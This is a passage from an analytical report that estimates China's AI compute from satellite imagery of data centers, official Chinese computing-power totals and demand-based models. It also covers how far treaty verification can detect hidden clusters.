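| Total | 81,000 H100e | Mostly 105,000 × 0.76; the 910Bs add little |

The power per chip in the table is inferred from the published totals. Dividing it by the combined overhead of 1.74 gives a chip rating of about 860 watts.

The occupancy rate is among the least certain inputs because it describes a district with many data centers, not Huawei's buildings specifically. If Huawei had filled its own buildings completely, the same cooling equipment would imply about 107,000 H100e. Assuming that Huawei made every chip is safer here than at most Chinese sites, since Huawei is unlikely to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's products.

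Cottier and Bye also checked whether Huawei had made enough chips to supply Horinger. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have needed about 11% of them. The estimate is consistent with those sales, but this doesn't confirm it, because a site half or twice the size would also have passed the check.

### Signs that a building is running

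A finished building may sit idle for months while the owner installs servers, so analysts need other clues to tell when it starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for moving fans. Many satellite cameras record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a different position in each color. Epoch AI saw this effect on the first building's cooling towers in June 2025, on a second building's in May 2026 and on a third's in August. In March 2026, what looked like water vapor appeared above the first building's towers, while a crane was still over the second building. Parked cars are another clue, though they show only that somebody is there.

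Epoch AI estimated the fourth building's opening date from a local government notice that the developer had filed for acceptance of the completed building around September 23, 2026. Allowing three more months to install the servers gives an opening date in late December. If that is right, Horinger will reach 104,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* relies more heavily on this kind of assumption. VNET, a data center company, owns the site, which is also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that it has 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger. Epoch AI assumed that each building opened three months after its structure was complete, and it reports no vapor or moving fans. It also does not mention reducing the estimate for empty racks. If a quarter of the racks were empty, as at Horinger, the site would have about 93,000 H100e, and the two campuses would have nearly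 equal capacity.

A data center may be running far below full capacity even when its fans are spinning. Epoch AI says the data centers it covers typically use an average of 60–80% of the power they could draw. Thermal images could help measure the difference. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking at roofs, chillers and substations with HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That would be sharp enough to tell a warm building from a cold one, but analysts have yet to show that they can estimate power use from such images. Epoch AI already uses thermal video from drones to see whether some sites are operating, but such footage would be much harder to get in a country that doesn't want its data centers measured.

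### How Horinger compares with the largest American site

The largest AI data center by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built and SpaceXAI now owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives it 1,112,000 H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. Cottier and Bye therefore conclude that Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2.

The 90% interval for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, would put its compute between 3% and 13% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has between five and six times as much IT power as Horinger. The rest of the gap comes from the chips, which give Colossus 2 about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt.

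Newer Chinese chips won't necessarily deliver more compute per megawatt. Horinger's next building should open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI projects that it will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 for the buildings running now. An analyst who estimated the new building's power from its cooling units and assumed it held 910Cs would overestimate its compute by about 75%.

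### How accurate the estimates are

The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as one calculated from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI concludes that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 170 megawatts, that means a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts.

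Estimates for new sites could be less accurate than those for the reference cases. Some of the errors on the reference cases were larger before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same data. The compute estimate is also less certain than the power estimate because it adds assumptions about occupancy and chips. For Horinger, the top of the compute interval is almost four times the bottom.

The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same confusion had turned 100 megawatts into 200, the result might have looked reasonable.

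The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as servers use more power in less space, but new designs keep appearing. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab planned for up to 800 megawatts and cooled without central chillers. Before applying the formula to Galaxy, an analyst would have to work out what its cooling equipment looks like and how much heat each unit removes.

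Images also can't show who uses a data center. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at VNET's site, but labels both entries speculative. The fifth-largest site in its database by power, DayOne Nusajaya, is in Johor, the Malaysian state where ChinaTalk placed its largest uncertain cluster. Images can help establish the site's power of 473 megawatts, but not whether a Chinese customer is using a given rack.

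### What permits add

In the United States, local records provide much of the information that a satellite image can't. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators planned and the power of each. Operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' combined capacity is a useful estimate of facility power. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

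Satellite images can show how much of a permitted project has been built. This matters because construction can stop partway, as it did when Microsoft's builders paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Images and documents work best together, as the Federation of American Scientists found at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had labeled two substations on a satellite photograph with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 megawatts. The utility's later plans confirmed this.

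Images helped enforce a limit at the same site. The Federation reports that xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines but that aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This comes close to verification in the strict sense, because the limit was documented and outsiders could count the turbines, which stand in the open. Outsiders have no comparable way to count chips under a roof.

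The Federation's guide is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, since its author helped annotate images for the database and left the power calculations to Epoch AI. The guide does compare Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus, which ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, with the published figure of 300. An estimate based on images alone could therefore have been a third too low or two-thirds too high.

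Permits are much less help in China. Epoch AI found a completion notice and a district occupancy rate for Horinger, but many governments don't publish files as detailed as those American counties put online. Without such files, an analyst can still measure finished buildings but has little evidence of what will be built next, especially where construction hasn't started.

### How much of the world the database covers

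Epoch AI estimated that the first 13 sites it covered held about 15% of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported 27% for July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, with 86 sites, and 46% by December 3. The rise over the year is real, but the interval around the 46% figure is far too wide for the increase from 44% to be meaningful.

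The site estimates partly overlap with Epoch AI's data on who owns which chips. For example, its figures for the chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data when it estimates what is inside a building.

Epoch AI gives no separate percentage for China. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese in September, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. The sites that Cottier and Bye discuss allow a rough estimate. Horinger and VNET's campus together have 204,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye think Huawei's campus at Wuhu is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If it has about 90,000, the three sites total nearly 300,000. That is about a sixth of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in mainland China in April 2026, and about a tenth of the rough total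 of 2.8 million for the end of the year. This kind of survey has therefore found perhaps 10–17% of China's compute, compared with 46% of the world's.

The rest of the mainland stock could be in smaller data centers. Holding the whole stock would take 22 to 35 campuses the size of Horinger, but Cottier and Bye searched the main data center hubs and found only two others among the leading candidates they reviewed that were likely to be as large. Epoch AI considers the database's coverage of sites under 100 megawatts weak in every country, because reporters seldom write about them and an operator can fit one into an existing building. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, fifty 20-megawatt sites would hold about 480,000 H100e, nearly six times as much as Horinger. The database also omits most data centers that opened before 2024, which probably still house some of the older chips in ChinaTalk's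 count.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial model from the research firm SemiAnalysis that tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, run by over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. These figures include ordinary data centers as well as those built for AI. Many of the original sources are in Chinese, and some of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, which helps explain why published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, so the public can't check it building by building.

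Its findings also suggest that a survey can go out of date quickly. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in less than a year, so an analyst who buys images annually could miss its entire construction. Many Chinese data centers also have high vacancy rates. An empty hall with its cooling installed looks much the same from above as a full one, and counting empty halls as full would make the estimate too high. Operators who disguise a site would make the estimate too low.

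### The gigawatt site attributed to Z.ai

In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If the whole site were running, it would be among the largest in the world and several times the size of Horinger.

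Epoch AI's imagery work doesn't support the claim that the site has a gigawatt in operation. The site is not among the five largest by power in Epoch's database, which would include any site above 473 megawatts. Cottier and Bye, writing four months after the report, also didn't name it among the Chinese sites likely to match Horinger. They may not have examined it, so its omission is weak evidence against a large building and somewhat better evidence against a large working cluster.

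The number of chips needed is a stronger reason for doubt. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 665,000 chips. If the gigawatt refers to the whole facility, with a peak PUE of 1.4, the number falls to about 475,000, which is still more than half of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. Z.ai could make up some of the number with other Chinese chips, but it would be competing for them with much larger companies. According to James's article, the company runs several clusters of 10,000 chips, each needing only about 15 megawatts. Most likely, the gigawatt is what the site could eventually draw, and only a small part of the site has chips.

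Analysts have tested a similar claim about Colossus 2. In January 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling at a site that was supposed to have reached a gigawatt. By August, Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 megawatts. For Z.ai's site, a gigawatt of facility power would require about two and a half times the cooling on Horinger's four finished buildings. An analyst with the location and one sharp image could check whether the site has roughly that much cooling.

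## Checking the count against official totals and estimated demand

Satellite surveys have located at most about a sixth of the AI compute that ChinaTalk counted in mainland China, so they can't confirm a national total. Analysts can instead compare the count with the national total the Chinese government publishes, and with estimates of how many chips China would need for the AI work its companies and users do.

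### What China reports

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is one of two Chinese agencies that publish figures for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), their term for computing capacity built for AI. MIIT's figure was 788 exaflop/s in June 2025 (Gu, 2025, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 1,882 in March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*). It rose to 2,185 in June 2026 (Zhou and Tang, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*) and 2,592 in September (Zhou and Zhao, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*).

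The other agency is the National Data Administration (NDA), which coordinates the country's computing hubs. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the NDA's total for the end of 2025, and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) gives its total for July 2026.

| End of | Agency | Exaflop/s | H100e, at 0.989 petaflop/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
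| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | NDA | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

Both NDA figures and MIIT's figure for June 2026 are explicitly in FP16. The other MIIT figures probably are too, since the 177% growth that the ministry reported for the year to June 2026 matches a rise from 788 to 2,185.

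The agencies' totals differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as saying the total was 2,400 exaflop/s at the end of June 2026, 10% above MIIT's figure for the same date. Mixing the two series can therefore create false jumps. MIIT's growth rate implies a total of about 1,054 exaflop/s in September 2025. Using the NDA's figure for December gives growth of 51% that quarter and 18% the next. If the NDA's figure was already 10% higher than MIIT's in December, the growth rates were closer to 37% and 30%.

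### How officials produce the total

The announcements don't explain the method, but two older documents describe how officials have collected such figures. MIIT's own think tank set out a formula in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021):

Intelligent computing power = the sum, over the last six years, of accelerator chips shipped each year × the average speed of that year's chips

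The formula covers GPUs and other AI accelerators, but not personal computers, phones, small devices at the edge of the network, or anything in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It drops a chip after six years, even if the chip still works. If MIIT still uses this method, its total is itself a chip count, and smuggled chips are probably missing unless the shipment data somehow include them. The method also gave China a surprising 52% of the world's AI compute in 2020, and the United States 19%. Pilz and colleagues found the United States five times ahead of China in 2025.

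The National Data Administration (NDA) surveys organizations every year. Its 2025 rules, *全国数据资源统计调查制度*, require state-owned groups, banks, laboratories and larger companies to report their computing power in teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second). Officials review the answers and query large changes, but the rules contain no provision for inspecting machines. The rules also don't specify a numerical precision, and they count GPUs and CPUs together. An operator could honestly report one H100 as 67 teraflop/s (64-bit), 990 teraflop/s (16-bit) or 1,979 teraflop/s (Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed with sparsity).

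Respondents report separately what share of their servers is for AI. State-owned groups calculate this share from the number of servers, while banks and data-service companies use storage space. Neither method gives the share of computing power. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports the total of 1,590 exaflop/s as one of the survey's results, but an annual survey could not have produced the figure for July 2026.

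The NDA has a third source, a platform that monitors computing facilities. In December 2025 it could monitor 857 exaflop/s (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). That was 54% of the year-end total, and the share had risen to 59% by July 2026. The rest of the total must come from other sources, such as operators' reports or shipment data. The platform covers 1,129 facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the December figure refers to the same facilities, they average about 770 H100e each, a hundredth of the compute at Huawei's Horinger campus. This supports the idea that much of China's compute is in small data centers that satellite surveys miss.

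### A change of unit

Official figures from before 2025 need particular care. MIIT put intelligent computing power at 90 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later the ministry's figure was 788 exaflop/s, but China can't have installed nearly eight times its existing stock in half a year.

At FP16, the older figure of 90 exaflop/s would be about 91,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk counts about 217,000 H100e in just the A100s, A800s and H800s that China had bought legally by October 2023. The older figure must therefore use another unit or leave out most of the chips, which helps explain the jump.

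It was probably in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), which CAICT used in 2021. A definition published by the Beijing government also measures data-center computing power in FP32. An H100 is about fifteen times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. In another article, Gu reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 exaflop/s for 2024, which fits the newer series.

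A change of unit would also explain why China exceeded its 2025 target by so much. The country aimed for 300 exaflop/s of computing power of all kinds, with AI making up 35%, or 105 exaflop/s, but it reported fifteen times that amount for AI.

Figures for "total computing power" are even less useful. The Shenzhen government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets targets for general computing in FP32, AI in FP16 and supercomputing in FP64. Adding these targets together gives a number with no clear meaning.

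Officials may also have reasons to report high numbers. China now wants 9,800 exaflop/s of intelligent computing power by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and local officials will want to show progress toward that target. A military or intelligence agency, however, might prefer to leave its machines out of the totals.

Provincial totals are easier to test than the national one because an analyst can survey a province more thoroughly. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou, in the southwest, passed 150 exaflop/s in 2025, more than 90% of it for AI. If that figure is in FP16, it comes to at least 137,000 H100e. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, the province's data centers would need nearly 290 megawatts of IT power, and satellite images could show whether they have enough cooling. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s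 Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives a total of 65.5 exaflop/s for that eastern province.

### Why "6,000 times" compares unlike things

After MIIT's announcement in April 2026, *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article published in The Star, compared the ministry's 1,882 exaflop/s with the computing power of China's machines on the TOP500. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those machines had a combined score of only about 0.3 exaflop/s.

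The two numbers are not directly comparable because the official total is measured in a 16-bit format, while Linpack requires 64 bits. The Star converts the official 1,882 exaflop/s to between 120 and 230 exaflop/s at the TOP500's standard. Using the H100's speeds gives 127 exaflop/s, though the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed varies from chip to chip.

After the conversion, the official total is still about 400 to 700 times the TOP500 figure. Most of the remaining difference is because the official total includes all the AI hardware officials know about, while few large AI clusters are on the TOP500.

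The same comparison would make the American company that owns Colossus 2 look secretive, although it has publicized the site heavily. Colossus 2 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 1,100 exaflop/s, about 600 times El Capitan's Linpack score. The ratio is also unstable. LineShine's entry two months later would have cut it from 6,000 to about 750, although China's computing power had hardly changed.

### How much the agreement proves

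It is better to compare the official total with the chip count. The NDA's 1,590 exaflop/s converts to 1.61 million H100e, 11% below the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The conversion uses 16-bit speeds and the count uses 8-bit speeds, but this makes little difference because most of the chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

ChinaTalk doesn't seem to have adjusted its count to match the official figure, since a reader brought that figure up in the comments. The agreement between the two therefore makes it less likely that analysts have overlooked a large part of China's commercial AI industry, or that officials have exaggerated the total several times over. But both numbers could omit the same secret machines. Both also measure rated speed, so they could agree even if many of the chips don't work.

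The test was also fairly easy to pass. If the errors in ChinaTalk's estimates of imports, domestic production and smuggling are independent, the range for mainland China is about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. Any official figure from 1,400 to 2,700 exaflop/s would have fallen within that range.

Subtracting the other lines from the official total doesn't give a reliable estimate of smuggling. Legal imports and domestic production come to 1.36 million H100e, which leaves about 240,000. But a 10% error in the official total, the size of the disagreement between the two agencies, would make the remainder as low as 80,000 or as high as 400,000. And if officials work from shipment data that exclude smuggled chips, the remainder isn't an estimate of smuggling at all.

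### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, by a different author, who started from what people use AI for. The two authors didn't share their results until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The demand calculation is:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The first number is the compute needed to answer users' requests if every chip worked constantly. The largest part, about 50,000 H100e, is for businesses that build AI into their own software. ChinaTalk estimated this from American data. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organizations each use more than a trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a year, and that about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Counting each at its minimum gives 290 trillion tokens, which would take about 41,000 H100e running all year at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour.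 ChinaTalk then allowed for other American providers and put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. It added 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems and 45,000 for surveillance, military and other uses, and it trusts that last estimate least.

Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, for example at night. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 H100e of work requires about 431,000 H100e of chips.

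The 128,000 H100e figure is for training. ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised that by half to account for likely underreporting. It then added estimates for training by other companies and state organizations, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the work requires 128,000 H100e.

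These steps give a minimum of about 559,000 H100e. To estimate China's whole stock from this minimum, ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, and considers 10% to 30% plausible.

| Share of all chips in use | Implied stock (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

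The last divisor alone changes the result by a factor of three, and ChinaTalk based it mainly on conversations and commonly quoted ranges.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 559,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs, but ChinaTalk also cites idle time between training runs as a reason for the 20% figure. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should be applied to the work being done at that moment, which is 237,000 for users plus an average of 34,000 for training. Dividing the sum by 0.20 gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published estimate. Reaching the published estimate requires assuming that only a fifth of China's chips are in service at all.

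### A check against official token counts

Chinese officials also publish data on AI use, which provide a check on the 237,000 figure. According to Liu, the NDA's survey found that the country used about 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, this would have required 3 million H100e running all year, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the entire stock.

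However, ChinaTalk uses a very different rate elsewhere. It estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e per hour. At this rate, processing the official token count would take about 190,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 237,000.

The true rate depends on the size of the model and on how many of the tokens are input. A chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. An analyst who doesn't know the mix of input and output tokens can use the same token count to support a demand estimate of either 190,000 or 3 million H100e.

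The token figures are also hard to reconcile. The Fujian government (2026) carries a report that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, which officials called exponential growth. At a steady exponential rate, use for the year would total about 8,000 trillion tokens, well under half of the survey's total. Either most of the growth came early in the year or the two figures count different things.

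### Combining estimates

Two estimates that agree are worth more if their errors are unrelated. Suppose both have a typical error of s, and r is the correlation between their errors. The typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Averaging reduces the error by 29% if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), but by only 5% if r is 0.8. Analysts can rarely measure r, but they can check where the data for each estimate comes from.

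| Estimate | Main evidence | Overlap with ChinaTalk's chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip ownership | Company revenue and sales estimates | Nearly complete for imports and Huawei |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Indictments, press reports | Large |
| Satellite surveys | Cooling equipment, sales data | None for power, some for chip type |
| Official total | Operators' reports, monitoring, perhaps shipments | Unknown |
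| ChinaTalk, demand | Token use, training runs, assumed utilization | Little |

The demand estimate depends least on ChinaTalk's other work but is also the least precise. The official total may be the most valuable check, though nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how independent it is.

A chip count adds up separate estimates. If their errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error dominates. In ChinaTalk's count for mainland China, the upper ends of the intervals are above the median by 110,000 H100e for imports, 196,000 for domestic production and 893,000 for smuggling, which combine to about 920,000. Perfect information about imports and domestic production would reduce this only to 893,000, so more research on Nvidia's accounts would hardly improve the upper limit.

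The demand estimate comes from multiplying and dividing uncertain inputs, so their errors combine as factors. Suppose the workload could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the share of chips in use by a factor of 1.7. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is about 2.4, which gives a range of roughly 1.2 to 6.8 million H100e. If both errors push the estimate in the same direction, the combined factor is 3.4.

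The match at 2.8 million is only weak support for the count. ChinaTalk's supply interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million means an error factor of about 1.6 in each direction. Combining it with a completely independent demand estimate with an error factor of 2.4, and giving the more precise estimate more weight, would reduce the factor only to about 1.5. That calculation also uses the 20% divisor unchanged, despite the apparent double counting.

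Adding up medians can mislead as well. Suppose ten clusters are rumored, each with a 30% chance of existing and a size of 100,000 H100e. Each cluster probably doesn't exist, so its median is zero, and the medians add up to zero. But on average three of the ten exist, so the best estimate of the total is 300,000. Smuggling and remote access have a milder version of this problem, since their true values could be far above the median but not nearly as far below it. A simulation should add the lines within each round and take the median of the totals. For ChinaTalk's four lines, this would probably raise the median from 2.8 to about 2.9 million.

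### What to do about a gap

When two estimates differ, an analyst should first check that they cover the same date, territory, chips and precision. This check would have caught the jump from 90 to 788 exaflop/s. Averaging the estimates without it can hide a mistake. The analyst should then compare the gap with the combined error. The difference of 0.2 million H100e between the official total and the chip count at the end of 2025 is too small to need an explanation.

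Since then, the official totals have grown faster than the chip count. Both agencies' figures rose by about 120 exaflop/s a month during 2026, equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100e a year. The rough update of the chip count added only about 1 million H100e for 2026, from Huawei's output and the H200s that reached the mainland.

The other half million could have several explanations, and each would leave different evidence. The update didn't include any new smuggling, which would supply about 480,000 H100e if it continued at the 2025 rate in Epoch AI's estimate. If so, trade records should show more unexplained servers. If the smaller Chinese chip designers sold more, their accounts and prospectuses should show it. Operators may also have installed chips in 2026 that they bought the year before. Official growth should then slow once they have used up their stocks. The agencies may also have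 started counting more of the existing data centers, in which case the totals would rise in places where satellite images show no new cooling equipment.

The H200s in Hong Kong could provide a clearer test. The 2021 formula and the NDA's survey both exclude Hong Kong, so the 600,000 chips reportedly there should not yet be in the official total. If Beijing lets them into the mainland and the official total tracks installed hardware, it should rise by about 590 exaflop/s as operators install them.

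## Searching for data centers that are hidden

A chip count and an official total can agree even if both omit a data center that the government keeps secret. Epoch AI's satellite searches usually began with a news report, a permit or a company announcement, and a secret site would have none of these. An analyst who wants to rule out a secret site has to search the whole country and needs to know how large a data center could go unnoticed.

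Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 megawatts. The chips alone draw 70 megawatts, and most of the rest goes to the other parts of the servers and the network.

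The power a hidden data center needs depends heavily on its chips. Huawei chips providing 100,000 H100e of compute would need about 210 megawatts of IT power, based on the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. The chips in Colossus 2 would need about 85 megawatts for the same compute. A secret Chinese site would therefore be easiest to hide if it used the newest Nvidia chips, which reach China mainly through smugglers.

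### What each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international agreements on AI. They identify three problems: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored locations, and finding hidden facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as violations require less compute. The table gives their judgment of three methods when the operator does not try to hide.

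| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Cooperation from the utility | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

As data centers get smaller, satellite images stop revealing them somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e, because their cooling equipment no longer looks unusual. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100e fits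 in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e relies on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million large buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads to check. Epoch AI considers its coverage weak below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's threshold. "Works" in the table therefore means the evidence is visible to someone who looks in the right place.

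Data centers are similarly hard to identify from electricity records. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see in a utility's data, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have steady loads too, and the United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. The records also miss sites that generate their own power.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if the operator tries to hide the site, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 H100e and fail at 10,000 and below. They base this on reasoning about what each method can observe, since nobody has run a public test with a deliberately hidden data center. Intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the published research suggests. Vibration sensors can help with underground sites, but they have to be close by, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Teague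 and colleagues conclude that underwater sites would be costly and hard to maintain, and that combining several detection methods would probably reveal them.

On this evidence, outsiders can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. That would be at most about 4% of the rough total for mainland China at the end of 2026, but it could be enough to break an agreement. Four of the eight proposals limit the total number of operations in a training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If training achieves 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could reach the highest limit in about five months, and 10,000 could reach 10²⁵ in about two weeks.

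### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip sales to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's data cover 20.2 million chips and identify the owning company for 15.7 million. (These figures are probably in H100 equivalents rather than physical chips, since the total matches Epoch AI's world total in that unit.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China as a whole and 3.36 million under a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace most of these, which would leave about a million unexplained as the most a hidden cluster could contain.

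This limit is only as accurate as the production data, and a state that makes its own chips can keep its output secret. The rough count for the end of 2026 includes about 1.78 million H100e of Chinese-made chips. If the true number were a fifth higher, the uncounted chips could fill more than four sites the size of Horinger.

Even foreign suppliers' records can be misleading for a time. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei. Those dies would provide about 1.1 million H100e in two-die chips like the Ascend 910C, before packaging losses. That is roughly as much compute as Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

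The limit also assumes that no chips with a known owner are in a hidden site. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and a government could order its companies to hand over some of their chips. For China, a safer upper limit is all the compute in ChinaTalk's April count that satellite surveys haven't located, about 1.5 million H100e. Most of it is surely in ordinary data centers, but chip counts alone can't show that.

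The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) before an agreement without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, if China started a year ahead and the United States carried out its side competently. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on the group's July 2026 post *Additional research for Plan A*. With a world total of roughly 43 million H100e at the end of 2026, the range would be 43,000 to 600,000 H100e. The group's own median is 1.5 million H100e, but it assumes a future world with several times as much compute. The group's members disagreed about the analysis while writing it, so the range is better treated as informed opinion than as a measurement.

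### Looking for small clusters in the power grid

Someone who expects satellites to find one large site might use many small ones instead. In distributed training, each small cluster trains its own copy of a model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Parshall (2026) asks in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* whether monitoring the electricity grid would reveal such clusters. The smallest cluster Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organization.

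Including cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, so a cluster would stand out on a home's meter. It would be less conspicuous among businesses, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. What gives it away there is that it runs day and night. Parshall measures this with the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

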